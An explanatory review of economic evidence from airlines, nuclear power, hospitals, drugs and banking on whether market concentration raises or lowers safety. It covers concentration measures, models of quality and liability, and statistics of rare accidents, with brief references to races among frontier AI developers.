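# Market concentration and safety: evidence from airlines, nuclear power, hospitals, medicines and banking, and what it implies for frontier AI

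## What do market concentration and safety mean, and how are they measured?

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms account for a market's sales or capacity. Economists have argued for decades about whether it makes an industry safer or more dangerous, and researchers now disagree about its effect on artificial intelligence (AI). Some expect a few AI companies to take more care than many would, while others expect them to take less. Both cite older industries as evidence.

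Those who prefer fewer companies mostly worry that competition makes companies rush. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the model, each firm splits scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is divided among more firms, more of it goes into speed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from industrial history. One of its examples is the Pinto, a car that Ford developed in a hurry to compete with imports and whose fuel tank could explode in a rear collision. Another is Boeing's rush to bring out a more fuel-efficient airliner to compete with Airbus.

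On the other side, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, describes how rivals can push each other toward safety, because they have reason to scrutinise competitors' systems and to publish safety research to look responsible. Forethought leans against merging Western AGI projects into one, though with much doubt, and its main fear is concentrated power rather than accidents. Tech Policy Press' *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them* adds that a concentrated AI industry would be more exposed to supply disruptions and better able to fight regulation.

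*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises a study of automation in aviation, which found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm safety as companies automate. The study cites the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max as a reason to expect companies to be cautious, because the fines, lost contracts and damage to reputation were so large.

### Measuring concentration

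The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the new firm holds 30 percent and the HHI rises to 3,400. Any merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the merging firms' shares, in this case 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab.

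According to the US Justice Department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, the index approaches zero when many small firms share a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight, so the index can differ between markets with the same number of firms. A market of four firms with 25 percent each scores 2,500, while a market of one firm with 85 percent and three with 5 percent each scores 7,300.

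Under the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 American merger rules, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Officials presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the market above that threshold and adds more than 100 points, as the merger in the example would. The threshold was 1,800 from 1982, rose to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023. A market of five equal firms, with an HHI of 2,000, would therefore have changed category twice even if its firms' shares stayed the same. These thresholds were set to flag harm to competition and don't correspond to any known threshold for accidents.

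Officials care about concentration because it can bring market power, a firm's ability to hold its price above cost, or its quality below the competitive level, without losing most of its customers. *Airline Competition* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed studies of airline mergers. In three of the strongest studies, fares rose by 1 to 8 percent on routes that lost a competitor. But concentration is only a rough guide to market power. Competition from low-cost airlines lowers fares more than competition among the big network airlines, so it matters who the rivals are. And airlines that meet on many routes may compete less aggressively, since each can retaliate on another route.

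### National and local markets

A national HHI can mislead when firms compete locally. Four airlines control more than 80 percent of US domestic air travel, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing record (2025), but a traveller from Pittsburgh to Bangor can choose only among the airlines that fly there. GAO gives a hypothetical case in which twenty airlines that each monopolise one region compete less than two airlines that both fly every route in the country. If the airlines in each case have equal shares, the national HHI is 500 for the twenty regional monopolists and 5,000 for the two nationwide rivals, which makes the regional monopolists look more competitive. On any single route, however, the HHI is 10,000 with a regional monopolist and 5,000 with the two rivals.

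Between 2008 and 2013, eight US airlines merged into four. GAO sorted the country's routes into five groups with equal numbers of passengers and counted the airlines that carried at least 5 percent of the traffic on each route. In the busiest group, the average number of these airlines per route rose from 3.99 in 2007 to 4.64 in 2024, probably because ultra-low-cost airlines moved in. In the least-travelled group, which has more than 10,000 routes, the average fell from 3.37 to 2.88.

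Most hospitals compete for patients within one city or region, so Gaynor and Town (2011), in *Competition in Health Care Markets*, computed the HHI separately for each US metropolitan area. The average was 2,340 in 1987 and had risen by more than 900 points by 2006. They left out areas with more than three million people because an area that large probably contains several hospital markets.

For safety, though, local concentration may be the wrong measure. An airline sets fares route by route, but it trains pilots and maintains aircraft for its whole network, so a merger could change safety even on routes where the number of competitors stays the same. Studies of fares and studies of accidents may therefore need different definitions of the market. In AI, the market is hard to define at all. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026,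 but only 8 that offer the best performance for the price. Data on market shares are also hard to get.

### Four things that people call competition

An industry can become "more competitive" in at least four ways, and they need not go together.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) reflects both the number of rivals in a market and their relative size. The airline mergers of 2008 to 2013 changed the HHI, while airlines remained free to set their own fares.

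The law determines whether firms can set their own prices. Economic deregulation removes government control over prices and entry, but it can leave every safety rule in force. The United States deregulated airlines in this way with a 1978 act, and average fares then fell substantially after inflation, according to Bet's *Competition in US Airline Markets*. In hospital care, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, sets the fees it pays, so hospitals have to attract its patients with something other than a low price. Gaynor and Town therefore separate studies of hospitals with fixed prices from studies of hospitals that negotiate theirs.

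A firm's profitability depends on its margin (what it earns on a sale after the cost of supplying it) and on many other things. The US airline industry was profitable up to 2019. The pandemic then cut domestic traffic in April 2020 by 96 percent from a year earlier, and the industry lost billions of dollars in 2020 and 2021. The same four airlines led the industry before and after, so a study that used concentration as a proxy for financial health would have missed these losses.

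The number of sites one operator runs can change without affecting any market. If a company buys ten nuclear plants in ten distant regions, customers in each region have as many suppliers as before. The company may still run the plants differently, because it can share staff and lessons among them. Economists use "consolidation" for both this kind of purchase and a merger of direct competitors, which obscures the difference.

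The industries that economists have studied most closely each test some of these and leave others alone.

| Industry | What changes or differs | Usual safety measures | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines after deregulation | Freedom to set prices; number of rivals | Accidents and deaths | Passengers and crew |
| Airlines after mergers | Number of rivals | Accidents and incidents | Passengers and crew |
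| Airlines in financial trouble | Profitability | Accidents and incidents | Passengers and crew |
| Aircraft makers | Number of rivals in a race to launch | Fatal crashes | Passengers and crew, who seldom choose the aircraft |
| US nuclear plants | Freedom to set prices; sites per operator | Incidents, inspection findings, workers' radiation doses | Workers first, then neighbours |
| Hospitals | Number of rivals, with fixed or free prices | Patient deaths | Patients |
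| Drug makers | Number of rivals; profitability | Inspection findings and recalls | Patients |
| Banks | Number of rivals; profitability | Failures and bad loans | Owners, depositors, taxpayers |
| Private inspection firms | Number of rivals | Passes that a strict inspector would refuse | Mostly outsiders |

Several rows have two entries, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, deregulation allowed airlines to cut fares and new airlines to enter the market at the same time, so either could have caused a change in accidents after 1978.

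### Measuring safety

Safety means freedom from serious harm, which is narrower than quality. For example, one study in GAO's review linked a 2,500-point rise in the HHI to flights arriving 3.7 minutes later on average. Later arrivals are a decline in quality, but they don't show whether crashes became more or less common.

Deaths are the clearest measure of safety and the hardest to hide. But in many industries they are too rare to compare firms, and in hospitals they depend heavily on how ill patients were on arrival. Accidents are a broader category. In US aviation, the term covers any event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers substantial damage. Incidents are less serious events that affect or could affect safety, such as an engine failing in flight without causing further harm. They are far more common, which makes statistical comparison easier, but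 the count depends on who reports them, so a company that encourages staff to report their mistakes can look less safe than one that punishes them for doing so.

Inspection findings reveal problems before anyone gets hurt. But the number of findings also rises when inspectors visit more often or are stricter, so an increase may reflect a change at the regulator rather than at the factory. Recalls, in which a maker withdraws a product it has already sold, are the most ambiguous measure, because they can indicate either a careless factory or a careful firm that caught its own mistake.

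All of these counts need a denominator, such as flights, patients or years of reactor operation. An airline that doubles its flights and has the same number of accidents has halved its accident rate.

It also matters whether the people harmed are the firm's customers. Passengers can avoid an unsafe airline if they can identify it, but people living near a nuclear plant buy nothing from it directly and so cannot take their business elsewhere. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the firm therefore ignores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes many potential harms from AI as externalities because they affect third parties, and notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

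In economics, a firm internalises a harm to others when it takes that harm into account in its decisions. *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings Institution working paper, suggests that AI producers in a concentrated market may do this better because rivals put less pressure on them to release products early. It also warns that relying on one model, or a small set of them, creates a new risk for the economy.

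### Telling cause from coincidence

Suppose a company buys ten power plants, while ten similar plants keep their owners. The purchased plants averaged 12 incidents a year before the sale and 9 after it. The others went from 10 to 8. Someone who looks only at the purchased plants will conclude that the sale prevented 3 incidents a year at each, while someone who compares the two groups only after the sale will conclude that the new owner is worse, with 9 incidents against 8.

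Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group affected by a policy or event with the change in an unaffected group. Here, yearly incidents per plant fell by 3 at the purchased plants and by 2 at the others, so the estimated effect of the sale is 1 fewer incident per plant per year. The remaining drop of 2 is attributed to whatever improved all the plants, perhaps better equipment.

The estimate is reliable only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sale. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they check whether the two groups moved together before the sale. Some of the merger studies that GAO reviewed did not include that test. Another merger can also affect the comparison group. For the 2010 merger of United Airlines and Continental, researchers could use routes that neither airline flew as a comparison, but Delta flew many of those routes and had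 itself merged with Northwest two years earlier. Two studies also found that United and Continental fares rose as soon as the airlines announced their plan, so counting the months between the announcement and the merger as "before" will understate the effect. Of the 143 studies that GAO examined in depth, it used 40 for its findings on mergers and judged only 13 of those particularly strong.

A deeper problem is endogeneity, which means that safety may affect market structure, or a third factor may affect both. In the example, the buyer might have picked plants whose managers had already started to fix safety problems. Incidents there would have fallen by 3 even without a sale, so the calculation would overstate the sale's effect.

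Safety can also affect concentration. An airline that has a fatal crash may lose passengers, run short of money and sell itself to a rival. The market then has fewer airlines and a recent crash, so a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that concentration caused the crash. A jump in fuel prices is a typical third factor, since it can push weak airlines to merge and to cut maintenance spending in the same year. Researchers therefore look for changes in market structure that did not result from firms' safety records, such as those caused by a law that takes effect in some states and not in others.

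## Why could competition make firms either safer or less safe?

Safety costs money, and a firm has reason to spend that money only if it gets something in return. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) mentions lower insurance premiums, lower wages and higher fares as possible returns for an airline. Competition can raise some of these returns and lower others, so we can't predict its overall effect from theory alone. Most of the models below are about product quality in general, including safety.

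### A monopolist's choice of quality

A monopolist has no rivals to lose customers to, but it can still profit from a better product if customers will pay more for it. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) explains why this incentive may not lead the firm to choose the quality that is best for society. When everyone pays the same price, that price has to be acceptable to the customer who is closest to not buying. The firm can therefore charge for an improvement only what that customer would pay for it, while the benefit to society depends on what all customers would pay.

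A monopoly can provide too little safety or too much. Suppose a monopoly airline carries 100 passengers and could make the flight safer at a cost of $10 each. On average they value the improvement at $18, but the passenger who nearly drove instead values it at only $5. If the airline wants to keep all 100 passengers, it can raise the fare by only $5, which doesn't cover the cost, so it doesn't make the improvement. The passengers lose a benefit worth $1,800 that would have cost $1,000. If the average value were $5 and the passenger who nearly drove valued the improvement at $18, the airline would make it even though it costs twice what it is worth.

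*Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation* (Beil, Kaserman and Ford, 1995) cites Spence's result that a monopolist sets quality too low when a regulator fixes its price. The firm can't charge more for a better product, and few of its customers have an alternative.

*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) found that a monopolist selling several versions of a product almost always offers lower quality than competing firms would. The monopolist makes the cheap versions worse so that customers who can afford the expensive one won't switch. This fits cars better than airlines, since everyone on a plane depends on the same engines.

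### Competition when prices are fixed

Fixed prices have the opposite effect once there are rivals. In a model by Gaynor, which Gaynor and Town present, every hospital receives a fixed fee per patient, as under Medicare, and competes on quality. The hospital's choice of quality, z, satisfies

z = (p − c) × (ηₛ + η_D) × q / k

where p is the fee, c the cost of treating one more patient, q the number of patients and k the cost of a little more quality. The two η terms measure how strongly quality affects demand. If quality rises by 1 percent, the hospital's share of patients rises by ηₛ percent and the total number of patients in the market by η_D percent. A monopoly already has every patient, so its ηₛ is zero. A hospital with rivals can also win patients from them, which gives it more reason to improve.

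The prediction that quality keeps rising as more hospitals enter assumes that patients respond more strongly to quality when they have more hospitals to choose from. If improving quality mainly involves fixed costs, such as buying a new scanner, each hospital in a city with many hospitals has fewer patients to pay for it, and this could outweigh the stronger response. The prediction also requires the fee to exceed the cost of treatment. Otherwise the hospital loses money on every patient it attracts and has reason to deter them.

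Gaynor and Town find that competition could either raise or lower quality when hospitals negotiate their own prices. It raises quality if patients give little weight to price, as well-insured patients often do.

Airlines had a similar incentive to compete on quality while the US government set their fares. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, mention evidence that regulation before 1978 led to excessive quality in areas such as flight frequency. But competition on quality may favour what customers can see, such as the timetable, over what they can't, such as the condition of an engine.

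### Margins as a reward for keeping standards

If customers can't judge safety before they buy, a firm can charge for a safe product and deliver a less safe one. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the prospect of repeat business would prevent this. They assumed that no court enforces promises, that managers put no value on honesty, and that a cheated customer immediately tells everyone else.

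Even with such well-informed customers, firms in a perfectly competitive market would always cheat. Their prices only just cover their costs, so they have no future profit to lose when customers leave. Customers would foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality. Firms keep their promises only if their continuing margin is worth more to them than the one-time gain from cheating.

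Many firms can earn such a margin at once, so it doesn't require a monopoly. New firms may spend their expected margin in advance on advertising or on equipment with no resale value. A firm that cheats then loses what it spent.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the margin must be. An earlier version, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the price of a product of quality q as

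p(q) = c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)]

where c(q) is the cost of the promised quality, c(q₀) the cost of the lowest quality that the law allows, and r the interest rate over the time between sales. If the costs are 100 and 80 and r is 0.1, the price must be 102. The extra 2 is enough to make honesty pay.

That calculation assumes that customers notice a cut in quality after one purchase. If they notice it only with probability d each time, r becomes r/d. With d = 0.1, the required premium rises from 2 to 20, and the price from 102 to 120. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of a quality that buyers find hard to judge even after purchase. Safety may therefore need much larger margins than the taste of a hamburger. A stricter legal minimum reduces the premium because the firm gains less by cheating. If the cheapest legal product costs 90 to make instead of 80, the premium falls from 20 to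 10.

### How price competition can remove the reward

In Shapiro's model, firms don't undercut one another because customers distrust any firm that charges less than the price needed to keep it honest. Kranton (2003) argued in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* that rational customers would sometimes trust such a firm.

A firm that cheats on quality this month saves the extra cost of making a good product but risks its future profits. Neither amount depends on this month's price. The firm can therefore hold a one-month sale, honestly promise the usual quality and gain customers who will later pay full price. Every firm can do the same, so the premium over cost can't last, and without it no firm has a reason to keep quality up.

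The argument holds only if the new customers stay. If most would leave after the sale, the firm would gain more by cheating them before they left, so they would be right not to trust the offer. Kranton also assumes that firms don't punish one another for cutting prices. If they do, even through an unspoken understanding, the premium can survive.

Medieval guilds are one of her examples of how an industry can protect quality by limiting competition. German butchers' guilds banned members from adding flour to lard or pumping water into carcasses to make them heavier. Guilds also restricted working hours and the number of apprentices. In the United States, the American Medical Association gained control over entry to medicine, after which doctors' average real incomes more than doubled and the quality of care improved. But guilds inspected their members' work and the medical profession kept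 out untrained practitioners, so these cases don't show that higher profits improved quality.

### A worked example

The next example uses invented numbers to illustrate how margins and customers' choices combine. A firm can make a one-time saving by skimping on safety. Customers find out with probability d, and a share s of them then leaves for good. The firm's full set of customers brings in a margin of m per period. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar received one period from now. Losing a dollar in every future period therefore costs δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The firm keeps its standards if

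saving ≤ d · s · m · δ/(1 − δ)

With d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.8 · s · m. Suppose a monopoly has a margin of 10 and would lose 10 percent of its customers, each firm in a duopoly has a margin of 7 and would lose 60 percent, and each firm in a crowded market has a margin of 3 and would lose 90 percent. The first row of the table gives the largest saving each firm would turn down. The other rows change one number at a time.

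| Case | Monopoly | Duopoly | Crowded market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 1.8 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Half of the monopoly's customers would leave | 9.0 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| A price war cuts the duopoly margin to 4 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| The crowded market's margin falls to 1 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 1.6 |

With the starting numbers, the duopoly is the most careful. The monopoly earns more, but its customers have few alternatives, and customers who leave a firm in the crowded market take little profit with them. If half of the monopoly's customers could leave, perhaps because travellers can drive instead of fly, the monopoly would become the most careful. A price war between the duopolists would make firms in the crowded market the most careful, while a further fall in the crowded market's own margin would make them the least careful. Predicting a merger's effect on safety therefore requires knowing how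 it would change both m and s.

The comparison also assumes that skimping saves the same amount in every market. That is reasonable for expenses that don't depend on the firm's size, as a safety department's might not. If the saving grows with sales, a small firm in a crowded market has less to gain by skimping, so the table overstates its incentive to skimp.

Detection matters as much as market structure. If d were 0.02 instead of 0.2, every figure in the table would be ten times smaller. Customers may also come back. According to Moses and Savage, an airline's loss of demand after a crash was temporary and averaged about 15 percent of one month's revenue, so reputation may restrain real airlines less than the example suggests.

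A firm that doubts it will survive the year gives little weight to later profits. If δ falls to 0.5, the duopolist's limit drops from 7.6 to 0.84. Banking economists use the term "charter value" for the future profit a bank would lose by failing. In some models of AI races, a developer that expects to lose also has little future profit to protect.

### Firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause

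Courts can make a firm pay for an accident, but only up to what it owns. Under limited liability, its owners can lose no more than they invested. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. A company with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment as a $30,000 one. An electric company with $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

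Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $10 million of expected harm, ten times its cost. But a firm with assets of $60 million can lose only $60 million. If the firm must pay for any accident it causes, the precaution lowers its expected payment from $1.2 million to $0.6 million. The firm would be spending $1 million to save $0.6 million, so it doesn't take the precaution.

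A negligence rule would make the firm pay only if it was careless. Under that rule, the firm would buy the precaution, because doing so would remove its whole expected payment of $1.2 million. Shavell therefore expects the problem to be smaller under negligence than under strict liability, which makes a firm pay however careful it was.

Shavell's result gives one reason to prefer large firms. If two firms with $60 million in assets each merge, an accident at either plant puts $120 million at risk. Even under strict liability, the precaution now saves about $1.2 million per plant and is worth buying. But the owners could undo this effect by placing each plant in a separate subsidiary with few assets of its own.

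More wealth doesn't always help, though. Friehe and Tabbach found in *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care* that a poor firm may spend more than the efficient amount on precautions, and that giving it more assets can increase the total cost to society. One reason is that a court can't take money the firm has already spent on precautions.

Limited liability can also make a bad gamble attractive. Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and debts of 95, so its owners' stake is worth 5. It can take a risk that is equally likely to gain 20 or lose 30. On average the firm loses 5, but its owners end up with 25 if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of 12.5. If it fails, the lenders bear 25 of the 30 lost. Putting off maintenance can be such a gamble, and it becomes more tempting if competition pushes firms close to bankruptcy. Rose adds that a firm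 short of cash may be unable to finance safety investments it wants to make.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

Reputation gives a firm little reason to avoid harming people who aren't its customers. Suppose skimping on safety endangers only families who live under a flight path, and passengers don't react. Then s is zero, and so is the right-hand side of the condition, in any market and however large the margin. A profitable monopoly would have no more commercial reason to protect those families than a struggling firm with many competitors.

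Outsiders do benefit from competition for customers when the same precaution protects both groups. Better aircraft maintenance, for example, protects both passengers and people on the ground. Gaynor and Town describe a similar spillover in hospitals. Heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital, but they get better care if it raises its general standard to attract maternity patients. Competition for customers doesn't encourage precautions that help only outsiders, such as a stronger barrier between a chemical plant and its neighbours.

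Owners might still protect outsiders because they think it right. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that competition makes this harder. If one firm cuts its costs by employing children or paying bribes, it can charge less, and more scrupulous rivals must follow or lose sales. Competition also lowers profits, which leaves owners less money to spend on their principles. But Shleifer expected competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and people with more money are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour. He argued from examples and didn't measure how often either effect outweighs the other.

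Liability gives the firm a reason to protect outsiders that doesn't depend on its customers. Under strict liability, the condition for keeping standards becomes

saving ≤ d · s · m · δ/(1 − δ) + a · min(H, A)

where a is the increase in the chance of an accident, H the harm and A the firm's assets. If skimping adds 1 percentage point to the chance of an accident that would do harm of 1,000, outsiders can expect to lose 10. But a firm with assets of 100 expects to pay only 1. It would skimp to save 5 even though this costs others twice as much. And if nobody can prove who caused the accident, the firm may pay nothing.

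Shavell considered several ways to close this gap, each with a drawback:

- **Compulsory insurance** makes the firm pay a premium that reflects the full harm. It works well if the insurer can check the firm's precautions and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care.
- **Minimum assets** keep out firms that couldn't pay for an accident. But a chemical plant might cause expected losses of only $100,000, and a rule that its owner must have $2 million would exclude some firms willing to pay that amount. Such a rule could also make the market more concentrated.
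- **Criminal penalties** can deter managers who have little money to lose, but prison is costly for society.

Direct regulation can require a precaution before anyone is hurt, whatever the firm's wealth. But the regulator has to know what to require, and a firm that follows every rule still doesn't pay for the risk that remains. Shavell therefore expected firms to do too much of the risky activity even where the rules are good. Safety rules also limit the effect of competition. As Rose points out, market incentives alone determine an airline's safety spending only if the airline would choose to do more than the rules require. Otherwise its spending also depends on the cost of complying, the chance of being caught in a violation and the penalty.

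Competition can strain the regulator too. Moses and Savage treat airline safety as the joint result of economic incentives, government surveillance and infrastructure such as runways and air traffic control. When deregulation brings in new airlines and more flights, the government may need more inspectors and more runway capacity. If it doesn't provide them, safety can fall even if the airlines' incentives haven't changed. Moses and Savage count that as a failure of government rather than an effect of deregulation on the airlines, but a rise in the accident rate wouldn't show which of the two had caused it.

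## What can be learned from accidents that almost never happen?

The worst accidents are the hardest to study because they are so rare. In Rose's data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, the average airline had 0.165 fatal accidents a year, or about one every six years. With numbers this small, a few extra crashes after a merger could mean that flying became more dangerous, or could just be bad luck.

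### Counting rare events

Suppose that every flight has the same small chance of an accident and that one accident doesn't make another more likely. The number of accidents then follows a Poisson distribution. If μ is the expected number, the chance of exactly k accidents is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). An airline that expects 0.165 fatal accidents a year has a 44 percent chance of having none in five years. If its risk doubled, it would still have a 19 percent chance of having none. Five years without a fatal crash is therefore weak evidence that an airline is safe.

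The expected number depends on exposure, the denominator of an accident rate. Rose's model is

expected accidents = D × exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where D is the number of departures and the x terms are features of the airline, such as its average flight length. The exponential keeps the estimated rate above zero. Without D in the model, a merged airline would look about twice as dangerous as either of its parents, simply because it flies about twice as much.

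Accident rates also depend on whether exposure is measured in hours flown or in departures. *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) gives Boeing's figures for 2002 to 2011. Takeoff, initial climb, final approach and landing took up 6 percent of a typical 90-minute flight but accounted for 51 percent of fatal accidents. Cruising took up 57 percent of the time and accounted for 11 percent. An airline that drops its short routes will therefore have fewer accidents per hour, even if each takeoff and landing is as risky as before. Measuring accidents per departure avoids this problem.

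Nuclear accident rates are usually measured per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) used a Poisson model with the number of operating reactors as exposure. It estimated that accidents costing at least $20 million occurred at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor-year, or about one a year worldwide.

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so a count typically differs from its expected value by about the square root of that value. When 9 accidents are expected, the count is typically off by about 3, or a third, but when 100 are expected it is off by about 10, or a tenth. If accidents cluster, the variance is larger and a Poisson model makes results look more certain than they are. Rose tested the airline data for this extra variance and found no sign of it.

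### How often would a study notice a change?

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. The airlines Rose studied had about 3 accidents per million departures in 1980–86 and 87 reported incidents per million in 1981–86. Suppose a researcher observes a million departures after a merger and knows that these were the true rates before it.

If the merger changed nothing, there would be six or more accidents 8 percent of the time and seven or more 3 percent of the time. A researcher who accepts at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm would therefore need at least seven accidents to conclude that the merger raised the risk. If the merger raised the risk by half, the expected number of accidents would rise from 3 to 4.5, but there would be seven or more only 17 percent of the time, so the study would miss the increase about five times out of six.

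| What the researcher counts | Expected before | Count needed to report a rise | Expected after a 50 percent rise | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in 1 million departures | 3 | 7 | 4.5 | 17 percent |
| Accidents in 10 million departures | 30 | 40 | 45 | 79 percent |
| Incidents in 1 million departures | 87 | 104 | 130.5 | 99 percent |

With only a million departures, a study that counted only accidents would detect a tripling of risk about 79 percent of the time, and a smaller increase less often. Real studies have less power, because researchers have to estimate the earlier rate from other airlines or years, and those counts are noisy too.

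If 3 accidents were expected after the merger and 3 occurred, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about a fifth of the old accident rate to almost three times it. A researcher might report that the merger had no effect, even though the data would be compatible with a large improvement or a disastrous decline in safety.

Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying*, points out that early studies found no significant link between airlines' profits and their accidents, but that they covered few airlines over short periods. One study covered 11 airlines over two four-year periods. Rose found a link in a larger sample.

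When accidents are rare, chance can also make equally safe companies look different. Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000) compared long-established US airlines by the chance that a passenger on a random flight would die. From 1987 to 1996, that chance was about five times as high at USAir as at the others. Yet if all the airlines had been equally safe, the unluckiest would have had a record that bad about 11 percent of the time. In the decade before, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'. *Airline Safety*, an earlier study of 18 US airlines, found that their fatal accident records differed less than would be expected from chance alone.

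### When nothing has happened yet

If something hasn't happened in n trials, the highest risk still compatible with that record, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without any complications.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If the risk in each trial is p, the chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

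p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. Eypasch and colleagues give the shortcut for n above 30, so smaller samples need the full formula.

Suppose five firms each operate for four years without a catastrophe. That makes 20 firm-years, and the formula gives an upper limit of about 14 percent on each firm's yearly risk. To rule out a risk above 1 percent, a researcher would need about 300 firm-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years for five firms.

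The 14 percent is an upper limit, so the true risk may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing such limits can mislead. Over ten years, a market with two firms provides 20 firm-years of data and a market with twenty firms provides 200. If neither has a catastrophe, the upper limits are 14 percent and 1.5 percent. The concentrated market looks riskier only because it has fewer firms to observe.

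### Near misses as evidence

When accidents are rare, researchers usually study precursors, which are near misses or minor failures thought to have the same causes as serious accidents. *The fair reward problem* (2019) argues that recording only whether an accident happened discards information, because some chains of failures stop just short of disaster. Nuclear power has had few serious accidents but hundreds of precursors.

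The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run an accident precursor programme since 1979. Plants must report safety failures, and analysts enter the most worrying ones into a model of the plant. The model estimates the chance that the core would have been damaged, given what had already failed. If a fault lasted for some time, analysts calculate how much it raised that chance, and generally count it as a precursor if the increase was at least one in a million. According to *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), analysts screened 165 reports from 2024, examined 24 as potential precursors and confirmed nine. An inspection finding added a tenth.

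Sattison (2004) explains in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* why the nuclear industry was well suited to studying accident precursors. The law already required plants to report failures, inspectors work permanently at every site, and penalties for hiding a failure are severe. The model also links each fault to a particular kind of accident. A broken emergency generator is a precursor because a plant that loses outside power needs the generator to keep the core cool.

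Even so, Sattison advises against using the programme's reports to judge long-run trends in risk, because its criteria and models kept changing. For example, the 1987 report counted 63 precursors, but only 33 were above the one-in-a-million threshold. The main reports left out events below that threshold from 1987 on, so the 1988 report's count of 32 should be compared with 33 rather than 63.

Counting precursors also gives small and large dangers equal weight. Hunter lists 74 precursors for 2015 to 2024, two of which account for about 65 percent of the total risk. Hunter finds no statistically significant increase in any group of precursors and takes this as a sign that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. This is reasonable evidence against a large increase in precursors as a whole, but very weak evidence against one in the most serious kind. If regulators expected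 two such events in a decade and the risk of them rose by half, a test like the one above would detect the rise about 8 percent of the time.

In aviation, there is weaker evidence that precursors predict deaths. Flight Safety Foundation reports that incidents and accidents per 100,000 flights doubled at major US airlines between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. When it compared airlines with one another from 1990 to early 1996, those with more non-fatal incidents and accidents had slightly lower death rates. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

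These correlations give no support for ranking airlines by their incidents. They also don't show that near misses make an airline safer. So few crashes killed passengers that the airlines' death rates were mostly luck, and even a good precursor of fatal crashes would correlate poorly with those rates.

### The dispute over Heinrich's triangle

Much of the belief that minor accidents warn of major ones comes from Herbert Heinrich, who wrote about industrial safety. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, his 1931 book claimed that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers draw this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the no-injury accidents at the bottom would also reduce the major injuries at the top.

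Critics mainly object that Heinrich's original data are lost, so nobody can check his ratio, and that minor and fatal accidents may have different causes. If they do, preventing minor accidents won't prevent fatal ones.

Marshall, Hirmas and Singer (2018), in *Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety*, tested whether the proportions of accidents of different severity stay constant, using data from over 50,000 Chilean economic units. They rejected the hypothesis statistically, but found the discrepancy so small that the proportions could be treated as constant for practical purposes. A sample that large can detect differences too small to matter. Studies of crashes usually have the opposite problem, because there are too few crashes to detect important differences. Stable proportions don't show that preventing minor accidents also prevents deaths.

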